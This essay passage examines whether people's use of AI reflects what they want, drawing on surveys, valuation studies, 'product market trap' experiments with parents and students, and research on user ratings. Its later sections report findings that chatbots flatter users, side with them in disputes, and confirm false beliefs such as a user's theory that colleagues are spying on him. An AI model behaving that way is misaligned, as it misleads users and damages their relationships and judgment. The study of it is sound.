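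The offers were also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much users would demand to give up access because users already have it, but asking how much they would pay for it would probably have produced lower figures.

Another limit matters more for acquiescence: the method cannot record a negative value, because the lowest offer was $1 and the area under the curve starts at $0. Suppose a user would pay $5 to have the assistant removed from her phone. She would accept any offer, so the calculation would count her as getting little or no value from AI, even though she considers herself worse off with it. If there are many such users, the total is too high.

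The study also leaves out AI's effects on other people, and possible harms such as addiction and loss of expertise. It asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, so a student who demands $200 may do so mostly because classmates would still have a chatbot. "Using AI because others do" covers experiments on whether people would rather a product didn't exist.

### Whether use and disapproval conflict

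The public can use AI and expect it to do harm without contradiction, partly because the users and the critics might be different people. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% expect AI to harm society. These figures add up to less than 100%, so in principle the two groups might not overlap at all.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In a survey published by Google, which sells AI products, 71% of people who don't use AI were concerned about it and 29% were excited. Among people who use it a lot, 14% were concerned and 86% were excited. The survey appears to have offered no middle option, which may have made the groups look further apart than they are.

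But simple arithmetic shows that the groups must overlap in the United States. If 70% of people do one thing and 60% do another, at least 30% do both. The same calculation works for any two shares that add up to more than 100%. It can be applied to Pew's figures, including those that Gottfried and colleagues give by age, and to a December 2025 survey described in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026):

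| Group | Use | Critical view | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Pew) | 49% use chatbots | 40% expect harm to society | 0% |
| US adults (Pew) | 49% use chatbots | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | 12% |
| US adults under 30 (Pew) | 66% use chatbots | 48% expect harm to society | 14% |
| US adults (Navigator) | 77% use AI | 70% are concerned about increased AI use | 47% |

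The real overlaps are probably larger. Gallup's figure of 68% worried among American daily users doesn't depend on this arithmetic, because Gallup asked the users themselves. So although users are on average less critical than non-users, a great many people use AI and are also critical of it.

A person can also approve of her own chatbot while disapproving of AI's effect on society. Pew's respondents were less negative about AI's effect on themselves than on society, and more positive still about its effect on their own productivity. Gallup found a similar gap abroad. In 25 of the 37 countries it surveyed, most people who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People are particularly worried about jobs, and a separate Pew survey, also of 37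 countries, found pessimism about both employment and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University survey of 1,505 American adults, found a more personal version of this contrast. Among the 1,163 who used chatbots, 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. But 55% of all respondents weren't confident that people in general would keep their ability to think critically, and 15% were confident. Some users may be right about both themselves and people in general, if they use AI more carefully than most. Other users probably overrate what AI has done for their own thinking. If so, their approval of their own use rests on a mistake, which makes it weaker evidence of what they would want if they were better informed.

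If people like their own AI tools and dislike the wider effects, their use still shows what they want an assistant to do for them, but not how widespread they want assistants to be or how fast they want companies to develop them.

Finally, AI's harms may come later than its benefits. Pew asked about productivity in the present but about society over the next 20 years. Someone can take a well-paid job at a mine and still expect the mine to ruin the river eventually. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the share of people worldwide who said AI products do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while anxiety about AI also grew.

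Whether this explanation is reassuring depends on where the later harm comes from. If it comes from everyone's use, one person who stops will hardly reduce it, so it makes sense for her to take the benefit while she can. If it comes from her own use, for example because she gradually forgets how to write a difficult letter, she may be giving too much weight to immediate convenience, as Beshears and colleagues describe in people who put off saving. A survey question about what people expect their own use to do to them could distinguish these cases, but "the impact of AI on you personally" combines the two.

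### Misgivings about one's own use

None of these explanations covers people who have doubts about their own current use of AI. The number of such people is uncertain. In a survey by the data company Statista, described by Richter (2026) in *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S*, 18% of Americans said they used AI but felt bad about it, while 25% said they avoided AI wherever they could and 28% were excited about it. Those 18% would be between a quarter and a little over a third of AI users, depending on which estimate of total use is right.

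About half of the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed (51%) felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Some 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, 39% sometimes felt they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated. In Navigator's survey, 77% of Americans used AI but 54% said they were comfortable using it, so at least 23% used it without saying they were comfortable.

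This is the best survey evidence that acquiescence might be common, but it is not very strong, because people can have reservations about using AI without acquiescing. Someone could feel bad about the electricity AI consumes or the artists whose work it learned from, and still decide that using it is worth it.

The Elon survey also contains evidence that many users judge their tools. Two thirds said they check AI answers against other sources, and 51% had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly. People who drop a chatbot for this reason are choosing, to some extent, which AI they use, though they may never have decided whether to use AI at all.

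### What data could tell these explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the answers and conduct of the same people:

| Explanation | What users think of their own use now | What users think of AI more widely | If declining becomes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and critics are different people | Approve | Approve | Use barely changes |
| People like their own tools but not AI's effect on society | Approve | Disapprove | Use barely changes |
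| People expect benefits now and harms later | Approve | Approve now, expect harm later | Use barely changes |
| Acquiescence | No settled view, or disapprove | Could be anything | Use falls |

All four could be true of different people, or of the same person at different tasks, as with Ana's appointments and condolences. Most polls would count her once, as a user. A better survey would include parallel questions about particular uses: whether she is glad she used AI for this task last month, what she expects it to do to her over several years, and what she thinks of everyone using it that way. Researchers would need to keep each person's answers linked, because separate national percentages show only the smallest possible overlap between the groups who gave each answer.

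Questions alone can't fill in the last column, so researchers could repeat the valuation study with real money. They would pay some users to go without AI, check that they did, and also offer to switch it off without payment. The existing study can't distinguish users who would accept the unpaid offer from those who value AI at a few cents. At the end of the month, the researchers could make it equally easy to take AI back or stay without it, and see who returns. Asking people to rate a chatbot right after using it is not a good substitute, for reasons covered in "Liking an AI's answer now and judging it later".

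A different experiment could address Diego-Rosell's question about cause and effect. Researchers would give a random half of a group of non-users free access to AI and some help getting started, then follow both halves for a year. If the half with access became less worried, experience would at least partly explain why heavy users are more positive. If not, the link probably comes from who chooses to use AI and who gives it up.

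Search companies could run the easiest test by making half of their users press a button to see an AI summary. If few people pressed it, that would mean most of the reading Pew found depended on summaries appearing automatically.

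## Using AI because others do

A student who would need to be paid $200 to give up her chatbot while her classmates keep theirs may also wish that chatbots had never reached her university. These preferences are consistent, because in the first case she would be the only student without a chatbot, and in the second nobody would have one. Estimates of what AI is worth to its users include only the $200.

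People are in a product market trap when they buy or use a product that they would prefer nobody had. A student is in this trap if she uses a chatbot because other students do but would rather nobody had one. Her use shows that she prefers having a chatbot to going without one while other students have them, but not that she prefers a university with chatbots to one without.

### How everyone can adopt what nobody wants

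Suppose the parents of a school class each decide whether to let their child use AI for homework. Using it costs a child 2 units of long-run skill. It also affects the child's standing in the class, which is worth 3 times the difference between the child's own use (x, either 1 or 0) and the share of other children who use AI (X):

payoff = 3(x − X) − 2x

| Share of other children using AI | Child uses AI | Child abstains | Gain from using |
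|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 100% | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Each parent does better by 1 if she allows AI than if she forbids it, whatever the other parents do. So they all allow it, nobody gains any standing, and every child ends up with −2. If none of them had allowed it, every child would have 0. No parent can get her child back to 0 alone, because forbidding AI while the others allow it would move the child from −2 to −3.

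A parent in this position hasn't made a mistake. Of the tests in "When a choice shows a preference and when it shows acquiescence", only offering her a collective rule would show that she would rather nobody used AI.

In this example she would pay at most 1 for AI, whether 20% or 80% of the other children had it. For demand to rise as AI spreads, each additional user must hurt abstainers more than other users. A teacher might set longer assignments once most of the class has AI, which would be hardest on the children without it. If an abstaining child lost 4X instead of 3X, and nothing changed for users, the gain from using AI would be 1 + X. A parent would then pay up to 1.2 when 20% of the other children use AI and up to 1.8 when 80% do. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) makes an assumption of this kind in its formal model of parents' choices.

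Demand can also rise because a product becomes more useful as more people have it. This happened with telephones, and few owners wished them gone. So rising demand doesn't prove a trap, and the first version of the example shows that flat demand doesn't rule one out. Evidence of a trap has to show that people who use a product would prefer that nobody had it.

### Parents who allow AI and would ban it

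Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues tested their model in spring 2025 on 1,992 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. In the main experiment, 993 parents in the United States each named the most they would give up to get their teenager a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, a paid version of Anthropic's chatbot, for schoolwork. The subscription was worth $60.

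The researchers chose one parent in a hundred to receive a prize and drew a random sum of money for each. The parent would get the subscription if her stated value was above that sum, and the money if it was not. Parents therefore did best by stating their true value. Someone who values the subscription at $25 but says $40 might receive it when she could have had $35 in cash. If she says $10, she might receive $15 when she would rather have had the subscription. Only about half of the parents correctly answered a question about the procedure, and the rest could not continue, so the results come from parents who understood it.

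Parents gave four amounts, one for each case in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Only the amount for the case closest to the real share would count. On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of additional use, so the average rose from about $17 at 20% to about $28 at 80%.

A parent who sees four boxes in a row may feel that the numbers should go up. The published version of the study, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), describes a check in which each parent saw only one case. The averages were $17.98 at 20% and $26.02 at 80%, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing all four cases.

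Still, parents would give up about $17 even when few other teenagers used AI. Some of that probably reflects the value they place on the tool for learning. Some may reflect a wish to get ahead, which in the worked example is equally strong however many teenagers use AI.

All the parents in the main experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used a chatbot scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. On average, this second group came to believe that AI harms students' skills, while the others still thought it helps. But the second group offered only 36 cents less for the subscription than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. 57% of them said they would prefer that no student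 be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who hadn't read about the field experiment.

It is a little surprising that demand didn't fall, because in the worked example, raising the loss of skill from 2 to 2.5 would halve what a parent would pay. The result is consistent with the formal model, since one child's lost skill may matter less if other children are losing theirs too. The explanation could also be more mundane. Nearly 95% of these teenagers already used AI, so their parents may have thought that three months of a better version would do little extra harm.

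Warnings did reduce demand in other versions of the experiment. In the second main experiment, which left out the sentence about AI's benefits, the warning lowered the average offer by about $4 from $22.50. A stronger warning in a later experiment also lowered offers. In both experiments, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

Parents might also pay more for a popular tool because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. If so, hearing that many teenagers use AI should improve parents' opinion of it and make them less keen on a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues told 674 parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, based on samples from an earlier survey. The two groups' estimates of use then differed by 15 percentage points. But their ratings of Claude Pro differed by only 0.18 on a ten-point scale and their support for a ban by 3 percentage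 points, and either difference could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was again almost the same. Parents are therefore unlikely to pay more mainly because they see popularity as a sign of quality, though these experiments could have missed a small effect.

The averages could still come from different people, with some parents paying for AI and others wanting to ban it. In the main experiment, 458 of the 993 parents (46%) said both that they would prefer no student to use AI and that their own teenager used it at least rarely. They made up about nine in ten of the parents who favoured a ban. This shows that many parents who would ban AI still allow it, but the working paper doesn't report how much they offered for the subscription, so the number who would also pay for it is unknown.

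The researchers asked the 458 parents for their reasons, and about 20% of them, or roughly 9% of all the parents in the experiment, mentioned keeping up with others. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20% as a minimum, since people often leave reasons out. But they also counted answers that may only mean AI is useful, such as that a teenager should know how to use it because it is so common. Other parents allowed only limited use, or use outside schoolwork. Some said they couldn't control what their child did, which is closer to resignation than to a choice. So the share of parents in a trap could be from about 9% to 46%.

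### Quitting TikTok alone and quitting together

The experiments on parents measured the wish for a ban with an unpaid question. An earlier study of social media attached money to both sides of the comparison. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what payment they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together, themselves included. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for people who used the apps:

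| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| User quits after the researchers ask the others to quit too | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The $55 and the $24 are consistent if being left out makes a user worse off. The average user is $24 worse off than she would be on a campus where nobody has TikTok. Since she would need to be paid $55 to quit alone, being the only person without it would leave her $79 worse off than on that campus. An ordinary estimate of TikTok's value would record a $55 gain for her. Among users who wished everyone could quit, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

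The researchers promised to carry out the campus-wide version wherever two thirds of students signed up. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that students thought this had about a 45% chance of happening for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so doubts about the plan probably didn't cause the result.

The exact shares are less certain. When the researchers asked users, without offering money, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The TikTok figure is far lower than the 60% who would be better off if everyone quit for a month. A month off with everyone else may appeal to people who would miss TikTok if it vanished. But even a third is a large share of users to wish that an app they use didn't exist.

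AI may trap people more or less strongly than social media does. A student who gives up a chatbot doesn't lose touch with her friends, but she may fall behind them in grades or job applications. Researchers could test this by asking students what they would pay for everyone on their course to go without chatbots for a month.

Traps also give companies a bad incentive, because a company can gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product, not only by improving it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone. The maker of Ana's assistant could do something similar by showing her family who hasn't replied yet. Ana would probably send more drafts, though they would be no better. A developer who took the increase as evidence of what she wants would be rewarding a feature that works by pressuring her.

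### When widespread use makes AI worse

Other people's use of AI can also harm a person by making the AI itself worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) analyses a game in which two people share the benefits of joint work. Each can do their part, skip it, or give it to an AI. Using AI takes less effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it, because developers train later models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

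With one set of numbers from the paper, two partners who both do their own work each receive a benefit of 4.5 and put in 2 units of effort, which leaves a net benefit of 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 units of effort. The first person to try it gets work that is just as good and ends up with 3. As more people use AI, its work gets worse. Once half of the population uses it, nobody gains by switching, and everyone ends up with 2.25, less than the 2.5 they had before AI existed. An AI user keeps the whole saving in effort but splits the loss in quality equally with their partner.

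Baumann and colleagues prove that this kind of loss always occurs when people have enough reason to do the task without AI and the decline is steep enough that some of them keep working by hand. Journalism might be an example. AI makes people better off when it does tasks that nobody would otherwise bother with, such as transcribing meetings. But people can carry the habit of using AI from one task to another, as when Ana gets used to sending AI drafts about train times and then sends one after a funeral.

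The model shows how such a loss could happen but doesn't measure whether it is happening. AI systems have so far improved even as AI-written text has spread, so the decline may be weak, or developers may be able to offset it. If the decline is weak enough, everyone switches to AI, and they are better off as long as the effort they save is worth more to them than the quality they lose.

### Votes against data centers

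On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have favored development. In the remaining contest, in Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

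About half of American adults use chatbots, so many of these voters probably do too. Their votes are still only weak evidence that people adopt individually what they would restrict together, because the votes were largely about local concerns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity demand, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to anger over pollution.

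A town that turns down a data center may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can keep using the same chatbots, which run on computers elsewhere. People oppose new airports near their homes and still fly. Data centers also run many services besides AI, and people were probably already arguing about the subject in the places that held votes. A vote would be better evidence about AI use if winning it meant the voters themselves would have less AI or pay more for it.

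### Whether wanting a ban is cheap talk

A parent gives up nothing by saying in a survey that she would prefer a ban. The warning about lost skills raised support by 13 percentage points, which shows that many parents took in what they read, but some may have just been repeating it. This objection applies less to the social media study, because students' answers could cost them money. Their unpaid answers about living without an app also tended to match what they would pay to switch it off. That is some reason to take the parents' unpaid answers seriously, though nobody offered those parents a real ban that they would have to pay for.

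The question covered every student, including the parent's own child, though parents may mainly want to restrict other people's children. In the worked example, a parent would do best (a payoff of 1) if only her own child used AI, but she can still prefer a rule that covers every student (0) to everyone using AI (−2). The students who used TikTok and Instagram likewise had to include their own accounts.

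Users' answers are better evidence of a trap than non-users' answers. Non-users had less to give up, and although 83% of them in the TikTok experiment would pay something for a shutdown, some may just dislike what other people do with their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students about map apps, and only 5% would prefer a world without them. So the students weren't hostile to phone apps in general, though they may have had something against TikTok.

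Even if people sincerely want a ban, it may not be justified. Studying hard, like using AI, improves one student's standing at the expense of others, and a tired class might vote to abolish homework. Most people wouldn't consider the vote a good enough reason to do so, because homework teaches something. The case for keeping AI out of schoolwork similarly depends on whether AI reduces students' skills, which researchers still dispute. Even among the parents who had read the warning, 43% didn't want a ban, and some of their children may learn more with AI.

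Changing the tool may help more than banning it. In a further experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 56% of parents would ban apps that solve maths problems for students, but only 39% would ban an AI tutor that guides them through the work. Parents offered more money for both products when more teenagers used them. If a better design reduced the loss of skill from 2 to zero, every family in the worked example would still use AI to keep up with the others, but no child would be worse off than if nobody had used it.

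## Liking an AI's answer now and judging it later

Many of the parents in those experiments let their own child use AI but would have preferred that no child did. People can also like an AI's answer at first and regret it later. Suppose Ana quarrels with her brother, and that night an AI assistant drafts a message listing everything he did wrong. She gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it. By Friday he has stopped replying, and she wishes she had written something else. A company that recorded only the thumbs-up would count the draft as a success.

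Researchers have found several situations in which people like what an AI tells them although it seems to do them no good. Some users approve of an answer and later wish they hadn't used it, or dislike their reliance on AI but keep relying on it. These cases count against premise 2 of the argument from adoption, that people prefer what they adopt. In other cases only the researcher sees a harm, and the user might still want the answer after hearing the researcher's reasons. Those cases don't count against premise 2. At most they count against premise 3, because they suggest that AI shouldn't always serve what people prefer.

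### Conversations that users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause one of these problems. A Claude model graded each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the grades they checked against human ones were at most one step apart, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

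The table combines these grades with users' ratings from a separate set of conversations. The rates of severe cases come from the summary that Anthropic published:

| Kind of problem | Example | Severe potential | Ratings when potential is moderate or severe | Ratings when the problem seems to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's theory that his colleagues are spying on him | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
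| Value judgment distortion | Claude declares a user's partner toxic and says she must leave | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action distortion | Claude writes a breakup message and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Ana's message to her brother might count as action distortion, unlike her message about train times.

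The ratings come from more than 500,000 conversations, held between late 2024 and late 2025, that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just because people enjoy talking about relationships more than fixing code. But few users rate anything, and those who do probably had an unusually good or bad experience. Each rating also covers a whole conversation. People who dislike Claude's approach may leave early, which would make long conversations look popular.

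The main gap is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. If Claude had asked Ana what she hoped her brother would do after reading the message, she might have liked that even better. The ratings show that users weren't put off by the answers they got, but not that they preferred them to a more careful alternative.

### What regret can and cannot reveal

The split in the table's last column partly reflects how the researchers found the cases, so checking whether users regret an answer after acting on it may be a less simple test of what they want than it seems. The researchers detected action and value judgment distortion largely through signs of regret, such as a user writing that a message she had sent "wasn't me". A user who has just written that is likely to press thumbs-down. They detected reality distortion through signs that a user had come to believe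 something false, such as thanking Claude for opening his eyes, and that user is likely to press thumbs-up.

The regretful users are still the study's best evidence of a conflict within the user. They asked for a message, sent it, and then disowned it. In the main sample, action distortion seemed to occur in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers examined each conversation separately, and someone who later regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But the study has no figure for how often people regret messages they wrote without help, and people probably often regret late-night messages to former partners even when they write them themselves.

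Regret also depends on how things turn out. If Ana's brother had answered with an apology, she might have been delighted with the same draft. A user who says a message didn't sound like her regrets sending it, while one who wishes it had worked may only be unhappy with the result. The first complaint is much better evidence about whether a user wants an AI to write for her.

Users may never regret an AI's answer if they don't find out that anything went wrong. Someone who sends a hurtful message usually gets a reaction, but a man who believes that his colleagues are spying on him may explain away any evidence that they aren't. Most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to express them, and some had ended relationships or confronted people. The researchers see a harm here that the user doesn't, although he would presumably object if he learned the truth, since he turned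 to Claude to find out what was happening.

Regret can show that a user objects to an answer, but a lack of regret doesn't show that she approves of it. Even when she does regret an answer, someone has to decide whether her later judgment should outweigh her earlier one. "What makes an attitude considered, and what authority it has" covers that question.

### Whether a preference model shares users' taste

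If developers trained a preference model on thumbs-up ratings alone, it might learn to favour disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude already favoured them. "Learning values from what people do" covers training on thumbs-up ratings.

Researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the chatbot to confirm a belief or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. For each one, they collected 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from a random batch of N answers, with N up to 32. The larger the batch, the more the preference model's scores affect which answer is selected.

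Suppose 40% of the answers to some prompt are disempowering, and a preference model picks one answer from a batch of N. A model that always avoided disempowering answers would pick one only if the whole batch was disempowering, with probability 0.4^N, or about 3% when N is 4. A model that always favoured them would pick one whenever the batch contained any, with probability 1 − 0.6^N, or about 87% when N is 4. If the model's scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would pick a disempowering answer 40% of the time for any N.

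The real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, came close to this neutral result. Larger batches didn't much change the share of disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model didn't favour these answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but didn't reliably disfavour them either.

That is mildly reassuring, though the test was artificial. The prompts were invented, and the model that graded the answers sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The preference model could also reward flattery on some topics and punish it on others, which could average out to neutral. And training can push a chatbot much further towards high scores than picking the best of 32 answers does.

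### Being told one is right

In an experiment, researchers can give different answers to people in the same situation and compare the results, which ratings of real conversations don't allow. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, made this comparison for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

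They first measured how common sycophancy is and found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined over successive versions of Claude.

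Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not.

After the real conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

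Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable answers. They rated these answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. A company that tested both versions of the chatbot on its customers would probably release the flattering one.

It is mainly the researchers who see this as a harm. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether anyone later regretted listening. No outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have talked some participants into apologies they didn't owe. The experiments also lacked a neutral answer, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. People may therefore have been avoiding criticism more than seeking flattery.

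Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, which suggests that some users would object if they knew more. If Ana likes an answer because she thinks it is impartial, but the chatbot would have taken her side whatever she had done, her approval rests on a mistake, as Sam's did when she took the wasabi for avocado. The researchers could test whether participants would object by telling them how the chatbot had been set up and asking for their ratings again.

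Distrusting AI doesn't seem to protect people much from being swayed by it. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but there was no clear difference in how far the reply swayed the two groups. So a person who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI may still come away from talking to one more certain that she was right.

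### Accepting answers without checking them

People who ask for the answer to a puzzle usually want it to be correct, so researchers can apply the users' own standard. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

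Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven such puzzles. Most could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with an explanation. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out your own.

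| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The gain when the chatbot was right was larger than the drop to 31.5% when it was wrong, although the drop is the result people tend to repeat. With right and wrong advice equally common, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than those without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a better-informed source can be the best policy. But people's confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, a bigger difference than the improvement in their answers would justify.

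In another experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they got, compared with 20% for other participants. Many people could therefore have checked more carefully but hadn't thought it worth the trouble, which resembles acquiescence. But even the participants who got money and feedback followed most of the wrong advice. Because they got both together, it's unclear which mattered more.

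Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people's willingness to give no answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI system almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't benefit participants on average.

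In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, the AI's advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, people in that experiment declined 35% of questions without AI and 1% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was involved, although people with AI gave far fewer correct answers.

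Payment makes it possible to judge these choices by what participants stood to gain. In one experiment, some of them earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing by declining. Answering pays only if one is more than 50% likely to be right:

| Paid participants | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 33% | 21% | 46% | 1.3 cents |
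| With AI | 17% | 2% | 81% | 6.4 cents |

Both groups would have done better by declining every question, but AI made the loss about five times as large. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payment before each question. Those with AI then declined somewhat more often, but still only 8% of the time.

These participants acted against their own financial interest, and they would probably agree if somebody showed them the figures. The result is therefore better evidence about users' own aims than the experiments on flattery. But their agreement is still an inference, since they felt confident and Marcoccia and colleagues don't report asking them to reconsider. The result also doesn't show how people behave when AI is usually right. Someone who has received good answers from chatbots all year has a sensible reason to trust the next one, but the researchers had picked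 questions for which past good answers were a poor guide.

### Users who dislike their own reliance

Some users notice a problem without a researcher pointing it out. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a semester-long team project. The teachers encouraged them to use AI. Many students didn't know the programming tools the project required, and deadlines were tight, so they had AI write code they couldn't evaluate. When that code failed, they often asked AI to fix it or tried a different AI, and understood their own project even less.

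In surveys and group discussions, some students disapproved of their own use of AI, either at the time or soon afterwards. One spoke of "shame" at relying on it instead of their own knowledge, and another called it "my best friend and greatest enemy". Others felt no pride in the project or said it didn't feel like their work. This is the clearest example in these studies of conflict within the user.

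It is harder to say what these students would have preferred. A student who is ashamed of using AI may still think it was the right choice with a deadline two days away. Her complaint would then be about the deadline, or about having started the course without the skills she needed. Some of these students seem more resigned than acquiescent, since they saw no practical alternative.

Halfway through, the course changed in ways that partly tested this. The teachers had already extended the first deadline. They then reduced the remaining work and taught a lecture and a lab on using AI well. One student reported relying on AI less because the lighter workload left time to look things up. Others began to have AI work in small steps they could check, or wanted to write more code by hand. If students use AI less once they have time to do without it, their earlier use probably overstated how much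 they wanted it. But these students had also learned a great deal by then, so the extra time may not have been the main cause of the change.

Cassee and colleagues caution against blaming AI for all the students' unhappiness, because some thought the project itself was pointless. They didn't count how many students surrendered their judgment, and some never did, particularly those who already knew the tools. The problem came out only when students described the experience in their own words, not in the fixed-choice questions, so a quick survey could miss it.

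### Users who think AI is worth its faults

Other people rely on AI heavily, know its faults, and have decided it is worth having. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day in 2025. They kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google paid for the study and employs several of the researchers.

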